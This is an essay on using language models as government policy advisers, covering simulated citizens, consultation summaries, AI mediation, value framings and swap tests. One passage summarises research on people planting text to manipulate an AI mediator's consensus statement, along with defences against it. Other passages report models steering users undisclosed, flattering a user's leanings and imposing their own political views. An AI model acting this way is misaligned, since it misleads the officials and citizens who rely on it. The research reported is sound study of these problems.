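relative error = Σ|prediction − answer| ÷ Σ|no-change forecast − answer|

For policies and shocks, the no-change forecast assumes that households don't respond. Claude Fable 5.1, the best language model, had a relative error 13.6 per cent lower. If the no-change forecast missed a household's spending by $500 on average, the model would miss it by $432. This modest gain excludes the question about tax and benefit changes, because people answered that question by choosing a category. Most models also beat the no-change forecast on tasks with categories.

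Gradient-boosted trees, a conventional statistical method, did better than Fable on most tasks. Across all the numerical tasks, they cut the error by 19 per cent, compared with about 12 per cent for Fable. But the trees needed training on each task, and a government considering a new policy has no past responses to train them on.

Models were worse at predicting people's beliefs about probabilities, such as the chance of high inflation. None beat the assumption that people would repeat their last answer, partly because more than a quarter of people did so in the ordinary forecasting tasks. A model that expects beliefs to shift more readily than they do could mislead an official about how the public will respond to new information.

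Even if an AI did these tasks perfectly, an official would learn more from it about people's interests and behaviour than about their values. A family that spends a tax rebate on car repairs shows what it needed that month, but not whether it thinks the rebate was fair.

### Delegates and trustees

In political theorists' terms, a model that represents voters could act as a delegate, predicting how they would vote, or as a trustee, judging what would be good for them. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, compared the two approaches using 100 voter profiles and four models from the GPT and Claude families.

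As a delegate, the model read a voter's profile and predicted a yes or no vote on each proposal. As a trustee, it estimated how well off the voter would be under each outcome, from 0 to 100, in six consecutive five-year periods. In this version, the researchers combined the estimates with a formula:

U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

Here u₀ is the estimate for the first five years and α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later periods. The trustee votes yes if U is higher for yes than for no. Suppose a commuter's estimates are 30 for the first five years and 60 afterwards with a road charge, and 50 throughout without it. With α at 0.5, yes scores 88 and no scores 98, so the trustee votes no. With α at 1, yes scores 330 and no scores 300, so the trustee votes yes. The vote switches when α is about 0.71, which corresponds to a discount rate of about 7 per cent a year. The researchers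 also tried a simpler version with one short-term and one long-term estimate.

On contested proposals, such as a higher minimum wage, giving more weight to the long term moved the votes towards the position each model gave when asked for its own view. With GPT-4o, the share of votes matching that position rose from 63 to 83 per cent. Averaged over the four models, support for more immigration rose from 59 to 92 per cent. The shift was largest for Republican and poorer profiles.

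| Voter profiles | Votes matching the model's own position, as delegate | As long-term trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Republican | 19% | 62% |
| Independent | 78% | 81% |
| Democratic | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

The other proposals covered five subjects on which experts largely agree, including vaccination and carbon emissions. On these, the trustee's votes generally moved towards the experts' position. Average support for restricting emissions, for example, rose from 75 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. Fulay and colleagues see a trade-off, in which a trustee makes better-informed choices on settled questions but imposes the model's views on disputed ones.

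However, the experiment can't show that the trustee was following the experts. On all five subjects, each model's own position already matched the experts', so a trustee that only moved towards the model's view would have produced much the same result. Testing this would take a subject on which the model disagrees with the experts.

GPT-4o also wrote all the voter profiles, so no real Republican voted or said whether the trustee had served them well. If models exaggerate how closely party determines opinion, some of the 43-point shift among Republicans may come from exaggerated starting views. Either way, an official who asks a model what is "really best" for a group should expect the answer to reflect some of the model's political leanings.

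### Summaries of what people wrote

The British government's tool Consult reads all the answers submitted to a consultation question and proposes a list of themes, which officials can change. A language model then assigns themes to each answer, and the tool counts how many answers fall under each theme.

In Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, the government team that built Consult reports its first test on a live consultation, about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures in Scotland. Six reviewers checked the themes Consult had assigned and left them unchanged for 60 per cent of responses. The average F1 score, a common measure of accuracy, was 0.76 out of 1:

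F1 = 2 ÷ (1/precision + 1/recall)

Precision is the share of Consult's themes that the reviewer accepted, and recall is the share of the reviewer's themes that Consult found. If a reviewer sees two themes in an answer and Consult finds only one of them, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. In an earlier test, two human reviewers scored 0.81 against each other, so Consult did nearly as well as a second person. But the Scottish reviewers saw Consult's themes before choosing their own, so they may have accepted doubtful ones.

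Consult was much worse at identifying reasons that its list of themes didn't cover. It used the label "Other" 47 times, while the reviewers used it 793 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they removed "No reason given", so Consult had recorded some people as giving no reason when their reason wasn't on its list. Reviewers made some of these changes by mistake or to mark a negative tone. They later found that most of the missing themes had been on Consult's first, longer list.

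Makinson and colleagues stress that these errors barely affected the ranking of themes, which matters most to policymakers. On most questions, themes moved by less than one place on average, although one theme moved five places on each of two questions.

But a ranking can hide the most important comment. Lazar and Manuali (2025) warn in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* that models tend to pick up what many people say and miss rare but important points, such as a brilliant idea or a small group's fear of serious harm. Consult assigns themes to every response, which is safer than writing a single summary, but its trouble with "Other" affects exactly these comments. The UK government said in May 2025 that officials would soon no longer read every response to major consultations, though they would always review the themes.

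Even an accurate count describes only the people who responded. The Independent Water Commission (2025) received 50,114 responses on how to regulate water companies in England and Wales, 48,345 of them through four campaigns. Consult helped to find themes in the written answers, while policy experts individually read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and environmental groups. This division was practical, but it made organised stakeholders more likely to have an expert follow their whole argument.

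The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* compares Consult favourably with humans on this review. Consult agreed with at least one of two groups of experts almost 83 per cent of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55 per cent of the time. But matching either of two groups is easier than matching one. If Consult had an independent 55 per cent chance of matching each group, it would match at least one about 80 per cent of the time. The F1 scores are a fairer comparison. They were 0.79 and 0.82 for Consult against each group, and 0.74 between the groups.

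Themes can also mix values with policies. In DSIT's example of a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, Consult might list "freedom of choice" beside "making healthy food cheaper". The first is a value, while the second is a policy that people might support for several reasons. An official would have to read some of the answers grouped under the policy to learn what those respondents care about.

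### Mediation among real people

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which searches for a statement that a small group can endorse. Researchers at Google DeepMind named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues described it in *Science* in 2024.

1. Each member writes an opinion on a question.
2. A language model drafts several possible group statements.
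3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picks a winner from the predicted rankings.
4. The members criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Members' views often moved closer together. Results were similar in an online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public.

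The third step is a simulation, but real members read the result and can object to it, which protects them against a wrong prediction in a way that a synthetic audience can't. They may still endorse a statement that is too vague to settle the question. For example, everyone might support "The city should cut congestion without hurting people on low incomes", which leaves open whether to introduce a road charge. Lazar and Manuali suspect that some AI-written consensus statements win support by being vague, and that people would be less willing to compromise if more were at stake.

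Related projects give participants different amounts of control. In Generative Social Choice, which Lazar and Manuali describe, GPT-4 wrote a set of statements meant to represent a population, and 84 per cent of participants said the statement assigned to them captured their view on abortion policy "excellently" or "exceptionally". The commercial tool Dembrane analyses recorded group discussions while people are still in the room, so they can correct its interpretation, according to Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026). Other research trains models to take part in a group's decision in place of its members.

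Participants can also attack an AI mediator by submitting text designed to influence the model instead of stating an opinion. Gudiño-Rosero's thesis studies these attacks using data from a 2023 deliberation experiment in Britain. They can amplify one view, suppress another or redirect the consensus, and their effect depends on how opinion is divided and on the rhetoric used. The thesis also tests defences, including a filter for suspicious text and extra training. An official who receives a consensus statement should therefore ask whether the participants approved the final wording, since they are well placed to notice if it isn't what they said.

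### Lazar and Manuali's objection

The philosophers Lazar and Manuali argue that even accurate systems could miss much of what makes democracy valuable. They say democracy treats citizens as equals, authorises those in power and holds them to account, and lets people practise civic virtue by taking part. It also gives losers a reason to accept the result, allows people to change one another's minds, and draws on knowledge scattered across society.

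Even if a model that votes on a citizen's behalf predicts the vote correctly, the citizen has taken no part in the decision and has met nobody who disagrees. The model also extrapolates from old answers, although a discussion might have changed the citizen's preferences. And whoever loses has little reason to accept the outcome. Anyone can check a majority vote, but nobody can fully inspect how a language model turned 200 opinions into one statement, or be sure that its bias didn't affect the wording.

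They object less to summaries, because the public still speaks for itself and officials still make the decisions. They think models could "definitely" help governments learn more from public comments, given careful standards for what a summary must preserve. They argue that those standards should be higher than for human staff, because different people's biases may cancel out, while one widely used model repeats the same bias everywhere.

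A defender of AI advisers can accept most of this and reply that the minister still makes the decision and answers to parliament and voters for it. The defender can add that the realistic alternative to a simulation is often no participation at all. If an official has until Friday and would otherwise guess what bus passengers think, using a model to find three concerns the official had missed doesn't harm democracy. Some stakeholders, such as people not yet born, can't take part anyway.

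This reply holds as long as the official uses the simulation to prepare for asking people, or uses it where asking them is impossible. It fails if the official doesn't ask people because simulating them is cheaper. A briefing that says "low-income residents support the charge" reads the same whether 400 residents said so or a model predicted it, so a minister may defend the policy in parliament as though the public had agreed to it.

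### Evidence and guesses

Evidence about people's values has to come from those people. Summaries of submissions meet that condition for the people who responded, provided the official can consult the original wording. Mediation meets it for those who took part and approved the resulting statement. Stakeholders' needs written into a prompt are only as reliable as the official's source for them.

A simulation of a stakeholder's views based on age, income or party is a guess, even if it gives fluent reasons. A digital twin is more reliable because it is based on the person's own choices, but its answer to a new question is still a guess until the person answers it themselves. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) argues against letting simulated participants stand in for the public in policy decisions, and *Readable, Faithful, Used* warns similarly about simulated group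 opinions.

Guesses are still useful for deciding what to ask. *Beyond the Townhall* notes that a simulated audience can suggest questions the public might raise about a project, such as its cost and timetable. If simulated hospital cleaners all object that a road charge would start before the first bus runs, the official can check the bus timetable and then ask real cleaners how they get to work.

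## Which framing an AI adviser should use by default

Hospital cleaners may tell an official that they can't afford a road charge, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give this relative to a traffic forecast and a manifesto promise to cut congestion. Most requests to an AI adviser don't specify the weighting, so the adviser needs a default.

Four defaults have serious support. The table shows how an adviser using each one would answer a minister who asks only whether to choose a road charge or more buses. It uses the invented city from the discussion of cost-benefit analysis.

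| Default | Nearest human counterpart | Reply to the minister |
|---|---|---|
| Expert analysis first | A Treasury economist | The charge, because its net benefit is higher |
| Stakeholders' values first | The organiser of a citizens' assembly | Whichever option the people affected would choose once they knew the facts |
| The official's mandate first | A career civil servant | Whichever option better serves the minister's lawful goals |
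| Several framings side by side | What the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. calls an "honest broker" | The charge if every pound counts equally, the buses if a poorer resident's pound counts double |

### Expert analysis first

Cass Sunstein defends cost-benefit analysis as a discipline for human officials. As a default for an AI adviser, it rests on three premises.

1. Everyone a policy affects should count, including people who never contact the government. Critics reply that an analysis counts only people with standing, and that somebody has to decide who has it. That is true, but a published manual makes the decision once, in the open, for every project. A public meeting gives standing to whoever has a free evening.
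2. Counting everyone takes a common measure. Without one, an adviser can't add a commuter's minutes to a child's asthma attacks. If the adviser leaves health or nature unpriced, as Ackerman and Heinzerling would prefer, the official has to weigh them against the total, and the common measure no longer settles the question.
3. One published method is safer than a method the model makes up each time. This is the best reason to want cost-benefit analysis from an AI in particular, because a model's advice can change with a stray phrase, whereas a second analyst can check a calculation that follows the Green Book. The trouble is that governments publish different methods, and the US government has changed its own twice since 2023.

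An adviser that serves officials in both London and Washington can sensibly follow each government's own manual. But it would do so because each government has the authority to choose, which is an argument for putting the official's mandate first.

### Stakeholders' values first

The committee behind *Understanding Risk* comes close to this position. So does anyone who would hand a hard question to a citizens' assembly.

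1. Evidence alone can't show how much of one value to give up for another. Some economists answer that people reveal such trade-offs in what they buy. But a family that drives to work because there is no bus hasn't expressed a view on how the city should divide its road space.
2. The people who will live with the result have the best claim to settle the trade-off. The political theorist Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 how hard it is to say who they are. Whom a decision affects depends on which options are on the table and which one wins, so a strict version of the principle would give nearly everyone a vote on nearly everything. For a road charge, a rough version still works, since drivers, bus passengers and people beside the ring road are easy to identify.
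3. The adviser can find out what these people value. Usually it can only guess, unless someone has asked them.

Frazier and Reddie (2026), in *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?*, want to measure how closely a model's judgments match those of a randomly drawn panel. The panel and the models would read the same facts and competing arguments in a hypothetical case, decide it and give reasons. The government would then favour the model whose decisions and reasons came closest to the panel's, with separate tests for fields such as policing and defence. The reasons matter because a model could reach the panel's decision on grounds that the panel rejects.

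Frazier and Reddie raise most of the objections themselves. If the panel makes a mistake, the test penalises a model that avoids it. Developers would train for the test, so the organisers would have to keep the cases secret until testing began. On abortion or guns, averaging two opposed camps produces a view that almost nobody holds. Frazier and Reddie would instead check whether a model represents each side fairly on such issues, so they give up on a single public view where people disagree most.

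Choosing the panel also means deciding whose views count. For a model used in immigration cases, Frazier and Reddie want a panel that mirrors the communities that appear before immigration courts, whereas the people who discussed immigration in America in One Room were registered voters. A model that passed would have shown only that it reasons much as the public does, and it would still lack information about what commuters in a particular city think of a particular charge.

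### The official's mandate first

The sociologist Max Weber gave the classic version of this position in 1919. He argued that a civil servant may object to an order, but if his superior insists, his honour lies in carrying it out as conscientiously as if he agreed with it. Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, applies a milder version to AI and compares a language model to a junior employee, whose work managers must direct and check.

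1. The authority to settle public trade-offs comes from law and election. Elections give thin instructions, though, and a manifesto may promise less congestion without saying who should pay for it. Still, parliament can question a minister about how she filled that gap, and voters can remove her. They can't do either to a model.
2. An adviser should serve the person who has that authority. The obvious danger is an adviser that helps a minister do something foolish efficiently. Human civil servants guard against this by separating goals from findings. The British Civil Service Code tells them to serve governments of different parties equally well, but also forbids them to ignore inconvenient facts. The minister may decide that commuters' time matters most, but can't decide how much of it the charge will save.
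3. The adviser can tell what the mandate is. This is the weakest premise. Most prompts come from an aide or a civil servant, and on the screen a hunch typed before lunch looks the same as a cabinet decision.

Models that favor the view a user already leans toward make the last problem worse. Ascher warns that these models will also write weak but arguable cases on request, and advises staff to keep their preferred conclusion out of the prompt. A department can go further by writing its legal duties and its minister's goals into the standing instructions of its own AI tool, a protection that officials using a general chatbot lack.

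Frazier and Reddie worry that officials will blame AI for their own poor decisions. Putting the mandate first makes that hard to do, because the minister supplied the goals. Supporters of this approach could make more of this advantage.

### Several framings side by side

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), Pielke imagines a visitor who asks where to eat in an unfamiliar town. An "issue advocate" argues for one restaurant, while an honest broker describes the whole range so the visitor can choose by taste and budget. Pielke mainly wants to widen the choice of policies. An AI adviser that acted as an honest broker by default would also show how the ranking of those policies depends on the values used to judge them.

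1. Reasonable people disagree about values even when they agree on the facts. Some framings aren't reasonable, however, and an adviser should leave out one in which bus passengers count for nothing. It needs some test for what to include.
2. Neither the adviser nor its developer has a mandate to choose among reasonable values. A developer might answer that officials are free to ignore the advice. But Frazier and Reddie fear that officials who use one model every day will gradually absorb its assumptions, in which case they may never notice that there was anything to ignore.
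3. Showing several framings leaves the choice with the official. Whoever picks the framings still influences that choice. An official who sees the charge and the buses ranked under two sets of income weights will think about income, and may never ask about air quality or a tram.

Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposes that as many people as possible on each side of a controversial topic should agree that an answer fairly includes their perspective. The same percentage of each side should approve. A briefing that 80 per cent of motorists but only 40 per cent of bus passengers called fair would fail this test, and one that 65 per cent of each group called fair would be better. Stray doesn't think accuracy is enough, because an answer can mislead using only true facts.

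The test narrows the adviser's discretion, but someone still has to decide what the sides are. Any adviser frames the issue by choosing which framings to present. This steers an official less than a single recommendation does, because an official who dislikes a visible weight can ask for another, but a framing the adviser has left out is much harder to notice. Pielke thinks honest brokering usually takes a group of experts with different views, since one expert rarely covers the range. A single model is more like one expert, even if it lists many framings.

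A busy official may also need a single answer, and the adviser can often give one with a condition attached. In the invented city, the charge brings better-off residents £15 million a year and costs poorer ones £3 million, while the buses bring better-off residents £3 million and poorer ones £5 million. If a pound counts w times as much for a poorer resident as for a better-off one, the yearly totals in millions are 15 − 3w for the charge and 3 + 5w for the buses, which are equal when w is 1.5. The adviser can therefore recommend the charge unless the minister thinks w is more than 1.5.

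That one sentence is more useful to the minister than "it depends". Longer answers are harder to review. Ascher argues that agencies shouldn't generate more AI text than their staff can properly review, and an official who receives seven framings may read none of them. The adviser should show only the framings that would change its recommendation.

### An air standard set without regard to cost

The US Clean Air Act requires the EPA to set national limits on common pollutants at the level "requisite to protect the public health", with an adequate margin of safety. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), industry groups argued that the agency should also weigh the cost of meeting the limits. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the Act doesn't allow this.

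An adviser that puts expert analysis first would look for the limit with the highest net benefit. If the head of the EPA chose a limit for that reason, the choice would be unlawful and a court could strike it down. The agency can still publish a cost-benefit analysis for the public and Congress, as it did for its 2024 standard on fine particles, but it couldn't use that analysis to set the standard.

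The same bar applies to stakeholders who care about jobs or fuel prices. Frazier and Reddie cite the ozone standard as a question on which a lay panel has little to offer until experts have explained the record, and they admit that the panel may then simply follow whichever expert framing persuades it. But setting the standard also takes a value judgment. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote in a separate opinion that the law doesn't require the agency to remove every risk, so someone has to judge how much risk to leave for, say, children with asthma who play outdoors.

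Putting the mandate first works well here if the mandate is the statute, because a head of the EPA couldn't authorise the adviser to weigh costs. Showing several framings also works if all of them are lawful. The adviser could compare a limit that protects most children with asthma to one that protects nearly all of them, and keep costs for a separate document. But if a state official asks how to meet the limit, the adviser should bring in costs immediately, because states may consider them when choosing how to comply.

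### Homes for people who don't live there yet

Suppose a town of 6,000 households is considering 400 new homes. Traffic and crowded schools would cost each existing household the equivalent of £100 a year. Each household that moved in would gain £3,000 a year from a lower rent or a shorter commute. Existing residents would lose £600,000 a year in total and newcomers would gain £1.2 million, so the homes pass a cost-benefit test only if it counts the newcomers' gains.

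An analyst who followed the Green Book would count the newcomers, since nearly all of them already live somewhere in the United Kingdom, but one whom the town had hired to study local effects might not. Counting people who don't speak up matters a great deal here. Katherine Levine Einstein and colleagues read the minutes of planning meetings in 97 Massachusetts towns and cities and reported in 2019 that only about 15 per cent of the people who commented on new housing supported it.

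Putting stakeholders first supports the future residents of the new homes as well as the current residents who object, because the result would affect the future residents more than anyone. Nobody knows yet who they will be, but the council could talk to people like them, such as nurses who work in the town and commute from elsewhere. That would be better evidence than asking a model to imagine them.

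If the official's mandate comes first, the default framing depends on who asks. A council leader answers to the present residents, while a national housing minister also answers to people who can't find a home. This difference is reasonable because the two offices have different jobs. But a council's adviser could then leave newcomers out without breaking any instruction, unless planning law requires the council to provide for them.

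If the adviser shows both totals, a loss of £600,000 and a gain of £600,000, the council leader can see that the decision depends on whose interests count. Residents may complain that the adviser has included outsiders, and Stray's test can't settle that complaint, because future residents can't say whether a briefing treats them fairly. The council leader can still give future residents little weight, but would do so knowingly.

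### A decision due within hours

A council leader has until six o'clock to decide whether to spend £2 million evacuating 3,000 people threatened by a rising river. If they stay and the river floods, about five people will die. If each life is valued at £2 million, that is a loss of £10 million, so evacuation is worthwhile if the chance of a flood is above 20 per cent (2 ÷ 10). Forecasters put it at 30 per cent, so expert analysis quickly supports evacuation. Presenting other framings would waste time, since most of them support the same decision.

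Pielke makes a similar point using the example of a tornado. The people in its path all want to survive, so they need to know where it is heading, and a debate about values would add nothing. He contrasts this with abortion, where no forecast could settle the argument.

Some emergencies involve conflicts of values, as the abortion debate does. Opening a floodgate might save a city by flooding 200 farms, and the farmers won't accept that this was a technical choice. If the decision is due by six o'clock, there isn't time to consult them properly. The adviser can recommend one option, state in a sentence who bears the loss, and follow the law and the emergency plan.

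Stakeholders can give their views when officials write that plan. In the years before the Covid pandemic, Lee Daugherty Biddison and colleagues at Johns Hopkins held public discussions in Maryland about who should get a ventilator if hospitals ran short.

When time is short, there are also some tasks the adviser shouldn't do. Ascher thinks agencies shouldn't use a model's output if checking it would take as much effort as doing the work themselves. Local staff can quickly check a list of care homes below the flood line, but they probably can't check a model's own flood forecast.

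### An order of priority

None of the four defaults handles all three cases well on its own, but an adviser can use them in sequence. It should start with the law, because officials can't use advice that ignores it, and then turn to the goals the responsible official has actually set. If the law and those goals leave a choice open, the adviser should show the framings that would change its recommendation, as briefly as the deadline requires. Expert analysis supplies the estimates throughout, and evidence from stakeholders helps identify which framings to show.

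A minister could still set goals so narrow that the advice leaves out poorer residents. A good civil servant would mention them anyway, and the adviser should too, in a sentence on who stands to lose most. Strict supporters of the mandate may call this overreach, but the minister still makes the decision and will need to know about the losses before the people affected complain.

### Officials and private citizens

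A citizen deciding how to vote on a road charge doesn't need a mandate and may vote for her own convenience. A minister's decision binds other people, so it needs reasons they could accept. An AI adviser can therefore help the citizen apply her own values without listing everyone who would lose out, but it should give the minister that list without being asked.

A model has more reason to withhold a verdict from a citizen than from an official, unless the citizen states her values and asks for one. If one model recommended the same side to millions of voters, it could swing a referendum. Stray expects AI to become the main way people learn about politics and therefore wants neutral answers. Advice to an official, by contrast, usually passes through colleagues, lawyers and perhaps parliament before it takes effect.

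An AI adviser often can't tell government officials from other users. City staff in Washington state used ordinary ChatGPT, and Germany's digital minister described his daily use of chatbots as private. A general chatbot should probably show several framings to anyone who doesn't state their goals, while a department's own tool can start from the department's goals. Someone who falsely claimed to be a minister would gain little, because the adviser would still give them the same facts.

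### Rules in force and in draft

In July 2025, President Trump ordered US agencies to buy only language models that are truthful, acknowledge uncertainty and act as "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the budget office's memorandum on the order, directs agencies to put these principles into new contracts and give staff a way to report violations. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract. Agencies may also ask for the results of bias tests, including those with paired political prompts. The memorandum doesn't apply to national security systems, and it expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

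When an official gives no goals, the order's position is closest to showing several framings. Frazier and Reddie read it similarly, as favouring a model that can make the strongest case for each side. When an official gives goals, the order's exception for judgements the user prompts moves it closer to putting the mandate first.

The word "intentionally" leaves a large gap, because nobody may have chosen many of a model's default priorities. The memorandum also doesn't say whether distributional weights count as ideological. The last two administrations disagreed about them, so either choice could look partisan.

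Enforcement may be weak as well. Hickok (2026) criticises the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its light scrutiny of existing contracts. A vendor could test only how well its model argues each side, which reveals little about the advice the model gives. Frazier and Reddie cite tests by *The Washington Post* in which Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 were the only leading models to answer policy questions neutrally most of the time, while ChatGPT-5.5 usually gave left-leaning answers. They note that agencies still don't know how large a slant should rule a model out.

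OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models, also comes closest to showing several framings. Under its 2025 text, models should have no agenda of their own and should describe the significant views on a contested topic fairly, with the best arguments for each. They should give each view space according to its support and the evidence behind it. This rule keeps out fringe views, but it could also leave little room for people with few advocates, such as the future residents of the 400 homes.

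The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude takes a similar position. It compares Claude to a judge, mediator or civil servant who serves people across political divides. By default, Claude should give balanced information, use neutral terms and generally not volunteer opinions on hot-button issues, though it should state clear facts plainly. Frazier and Reddie point out that the constitution also says Claude should be a "good, wise, and virtuous agent", while the Model Spec relies more on explicit instructions. Being such an agent can conflict with not volunteering opinions, since a wise agent might well have a view on who should pay for a road.

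Both companies' rules deal mainly with controversies that are easy to recognise. Comparing a road charge with a bus plan may look like routine analysis, and choosing a discount rate hardly looks political, so a model could follow the rules on controversial issues and still choose the framing without mentioning it.

Microsoft's draft code of September 2026 comes closest to putting the mandate first. According to *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026), the code ranks highest, followed by the policies of "operators" (organisations that build products on Microsoft's models) and then users' preferences. If a department builds its own tool, its standing instructions would therefore outrank an aide's passing remark, which is roughly what a defender of the mandate should want. But if an outside supplier builds the tool, the supplier may be the operator, and its policies would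 outrank the minister's wishes.

Microsoft's draft code of conduct mainly concerns human control, such as never resisting shutdown, and the company isn't yet using it in training. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, said that would begin after a six-week public consultation, according to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). The code covers only Microsoft's own MAI models and, Hennis notes, not other companies' models that Microsoft hosts. A government that buys Copilot would have to ask which model answers its officials to know whether the code applied.

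## How to show the framing choices behind a recommendation

When an official asks a model a question about roads or buses, the answer has to include how the model framed that particular question, because the official can't find this in the company's published rules. The information has to be in a form that a minister can read in a minute and an analyst can check.

### What a framing statement contains

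A useful statement covers five things.

- The problem as the adviser understood it. "Reduce peak-hour traffic" and "help people get to work" produce different shortlists.
- The options left out, with a reason for each. An adviser can only list options it considered, so someone who knows the subject should check this part first.
- Who has standing, including a note of the people whose gains and losses the analysis ignores.
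- The measures and weights, including equal weights and any effect that has no figure.
- What would change the answer, and how far it would have to move.

A statement for the invented city might read:

> We recommend the road charge, unless you think a pound matters more than 1.5 times as much to a poorer resident as to a better-off one, in which case we recommend the buses. The charge would cost poorer residents £3 million a year. We treat peak-hour congestion as the problem, and we count effects on city residents but not on commuters from outside. We left out a tram because it would take more than five years to build, and a charge whose revenue pays for buses because nobody has costed one. Our figures cover journey times, fares and charges over 30 years. If every pound counts equally, the charge is ahead by £4 million a year. The buses would overtake it if the charge's benefits fell short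 of the forecast by more than that, or if the cleaner air from the buses, which we haven't valued, were worth more than that.

The condition comes first, so a minister who reads only two sentences still learns that the advice depends on a value judgement. A good official would probably stop at the second paragraph, because a charge that pays for buses might be better than both options, and estimating the costs of such a charge may be the best use of the next week.

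A model can also describe a framing that had little effect on its recommendation. Models often steer users without saying so, and a tidy list of assumptions could make that harder to spot. An official can test the stated framing by telling the model, in a new conversation, that a pound counts double for poorer residents. If the model still recommends the charge, its advice doesn't depend on the condition it stated. An analyst should do the arithmetic in a spreadsheet.

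### The break-even weight

The 1.5 in the statement is the break-even weight, at which the ranking of the two options reverses. If w is the weight on a poorer resident's pound, the yearly totals are equal when 15 − 3w = 3 + 5w, or 12 = 8w. Compared with the buses, the charge leaves better-off residents £12 million a year richer and poorer residents £8 million a year worse off. If w is above 1.5, the weighted £8 million loss is larger than the £12 million gain, so the buses rank higher.

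An official can compare 1.5 with weights that others have defended. The Green Book's formula, which uses an exponent of 1.3, gives a relative weight of 1.5 when better-off households have about 37 per cent more income than poorer ones (1.37^1.3 ≈ 1.5). If poorer households have £30,000 a year, the formula favours the buses once better-off households have more than about £41,000. A minister could still choose the charge in that case, but would know that the Treasury's weights favoured the buses.

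The break-even weight is only as accurate as the forecasts used to calculate it. If the charge might bring better-off residents anything from £13 million to £17 million a year, the weight could be anywhere from 1.25 to 1.75, and the adviser should give that range. Sometimes no weight reverses the ranking. If the charge also brought poorer residents £6 million a year, both groups would do better under it than under the buses, and the minister wouldn't need to choose a weight.

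A break-even weight is much more useful than a general warning such as "this AI may be biased". The warning appears under good and bad answers alike, so an official can't use it to decide which ones to doubt. It also leaves out whom the bias favours and whether the bias is large enough to change the decision. The break-even weight shows the group, the direction and the point where the decision changes. The official can then ask commuters or colleagues whether they would set the weight above or below 1.5. But it covers only the values included in the calculation, so the official still needs the rest of the statement to see what is missing.

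### AlgorithmWatch's guidelines

AlgorithmWatch published the guidelines that contain the congestion example on 5 August 2026. In them, Helming and Marsh ask officials to treat every chatbot answer as a first draft that "reflects choices you didn't make", and to show how they challenged or accepted those choices. The guidelines set out seven steps.

1. Decide whether the guidelines apply. They do if the chatbot could affect the goal, whose interests come first, the options or the justification. Copying figures from documents into a table usually doesn't count.
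2. Name one owner, who answers for what the team accepts from the chatbot, and someone else to check the work.
3. Make sure both know the risks, such as a chatbot that tells the owner what he or she wants to hear.
4. Challenge the answers. The owner varies the prompts, runs swap tests, and consults experts and other sources without the chatbot.
5. Keep a short record of what the chatbot contributed, what the team accepted or doubted, and which other framings it considered.
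6. Have the checker read the record, and repeat the earlier steps if the checker isn't satisfied.
7. Review a sample of the team's work from time to time and update the guidance.

Helming and Marsh illustrate the steps with scenes from an imaginary transport department. Before opening a chatbot, the owner, Alex, uses the department's existing material to list the main stakeholders, their interests and the likely trade-offs, and sends the list to the checker, Morgan. Alex then puts each group's interests into the prompt in turn and asks for several ranked options with sources. Alex labels any additions made to the list after using the chatbot, so Morgan can see which ideas came later. Morgan also plans to ask outside experts for their proposals before showing them the department's, because a draft shortlist would direct the conversation.

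The early list is worth making because varying the prompts can't reliably reveal a group that neither the official nor the model has thought of, and comparing answers with colleagues may not reveal it either. If five officials ask similar questions and are all advised to introduce a road charge, Helming and Marsh would treat the matching advice as a sign of shared influence rather than independent agreement.

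Some experimental evidence supports working alone before using a chatbot, provided there is time. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 Americans to play city council members. A company had polluted the water and offered to deal with it if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes to read seven documents of varying reliability and write an essay defending their decision. Some could use a chatbot from the start, some only in the last third of the time and some not at all. The essays earned points mainly for valid arguments, references to the documents and judgements about which sources to trust.

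When people had 10 minutes, those who had the chatbot only for the first third of the time scored 3.80 on average, compared with 2.75 for those who never had it. But when people had 30 minutes, those who began without the chatbot tended to write better essays than those who began with it. People who had the chatbot from the start also remembered less of the documents than those who never had it. Those who got it late wrote less one-sided essays than those who never had it, with about as many arguments.

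The participants weren't officials, and the scoring rewarded the number of good arguments more than the quality of the decision. Still, the results suggest that Alex's method suits a brief due in two weeks better than one due in ten minutes. An official in a hurry may do better to start with the chatbot and spend the remaining time looking for anyone its answer leaves out.

### Running a swap test

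A swap test compares a model's answers to two versions of a question that differ in one detail. Each version needs several attempts because the answers vary even when the question stays the same. Suppose a civil servant wants to know whether the minister's party affects the advice. She asks the question ten times on behalf of a minister from one party and ten times for a minister from the other, starting a new conversation each time and changing nothing else.

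If the model recommends the charge eight times for the first minister and three times for the second, chance alone would produce a gap that wide about 7 per cent of the time, which is a reason to run more tests. If the counts are nine and two, that probability is below 1 per cent, and the civil servant can be fairly confident that the party made a difference.

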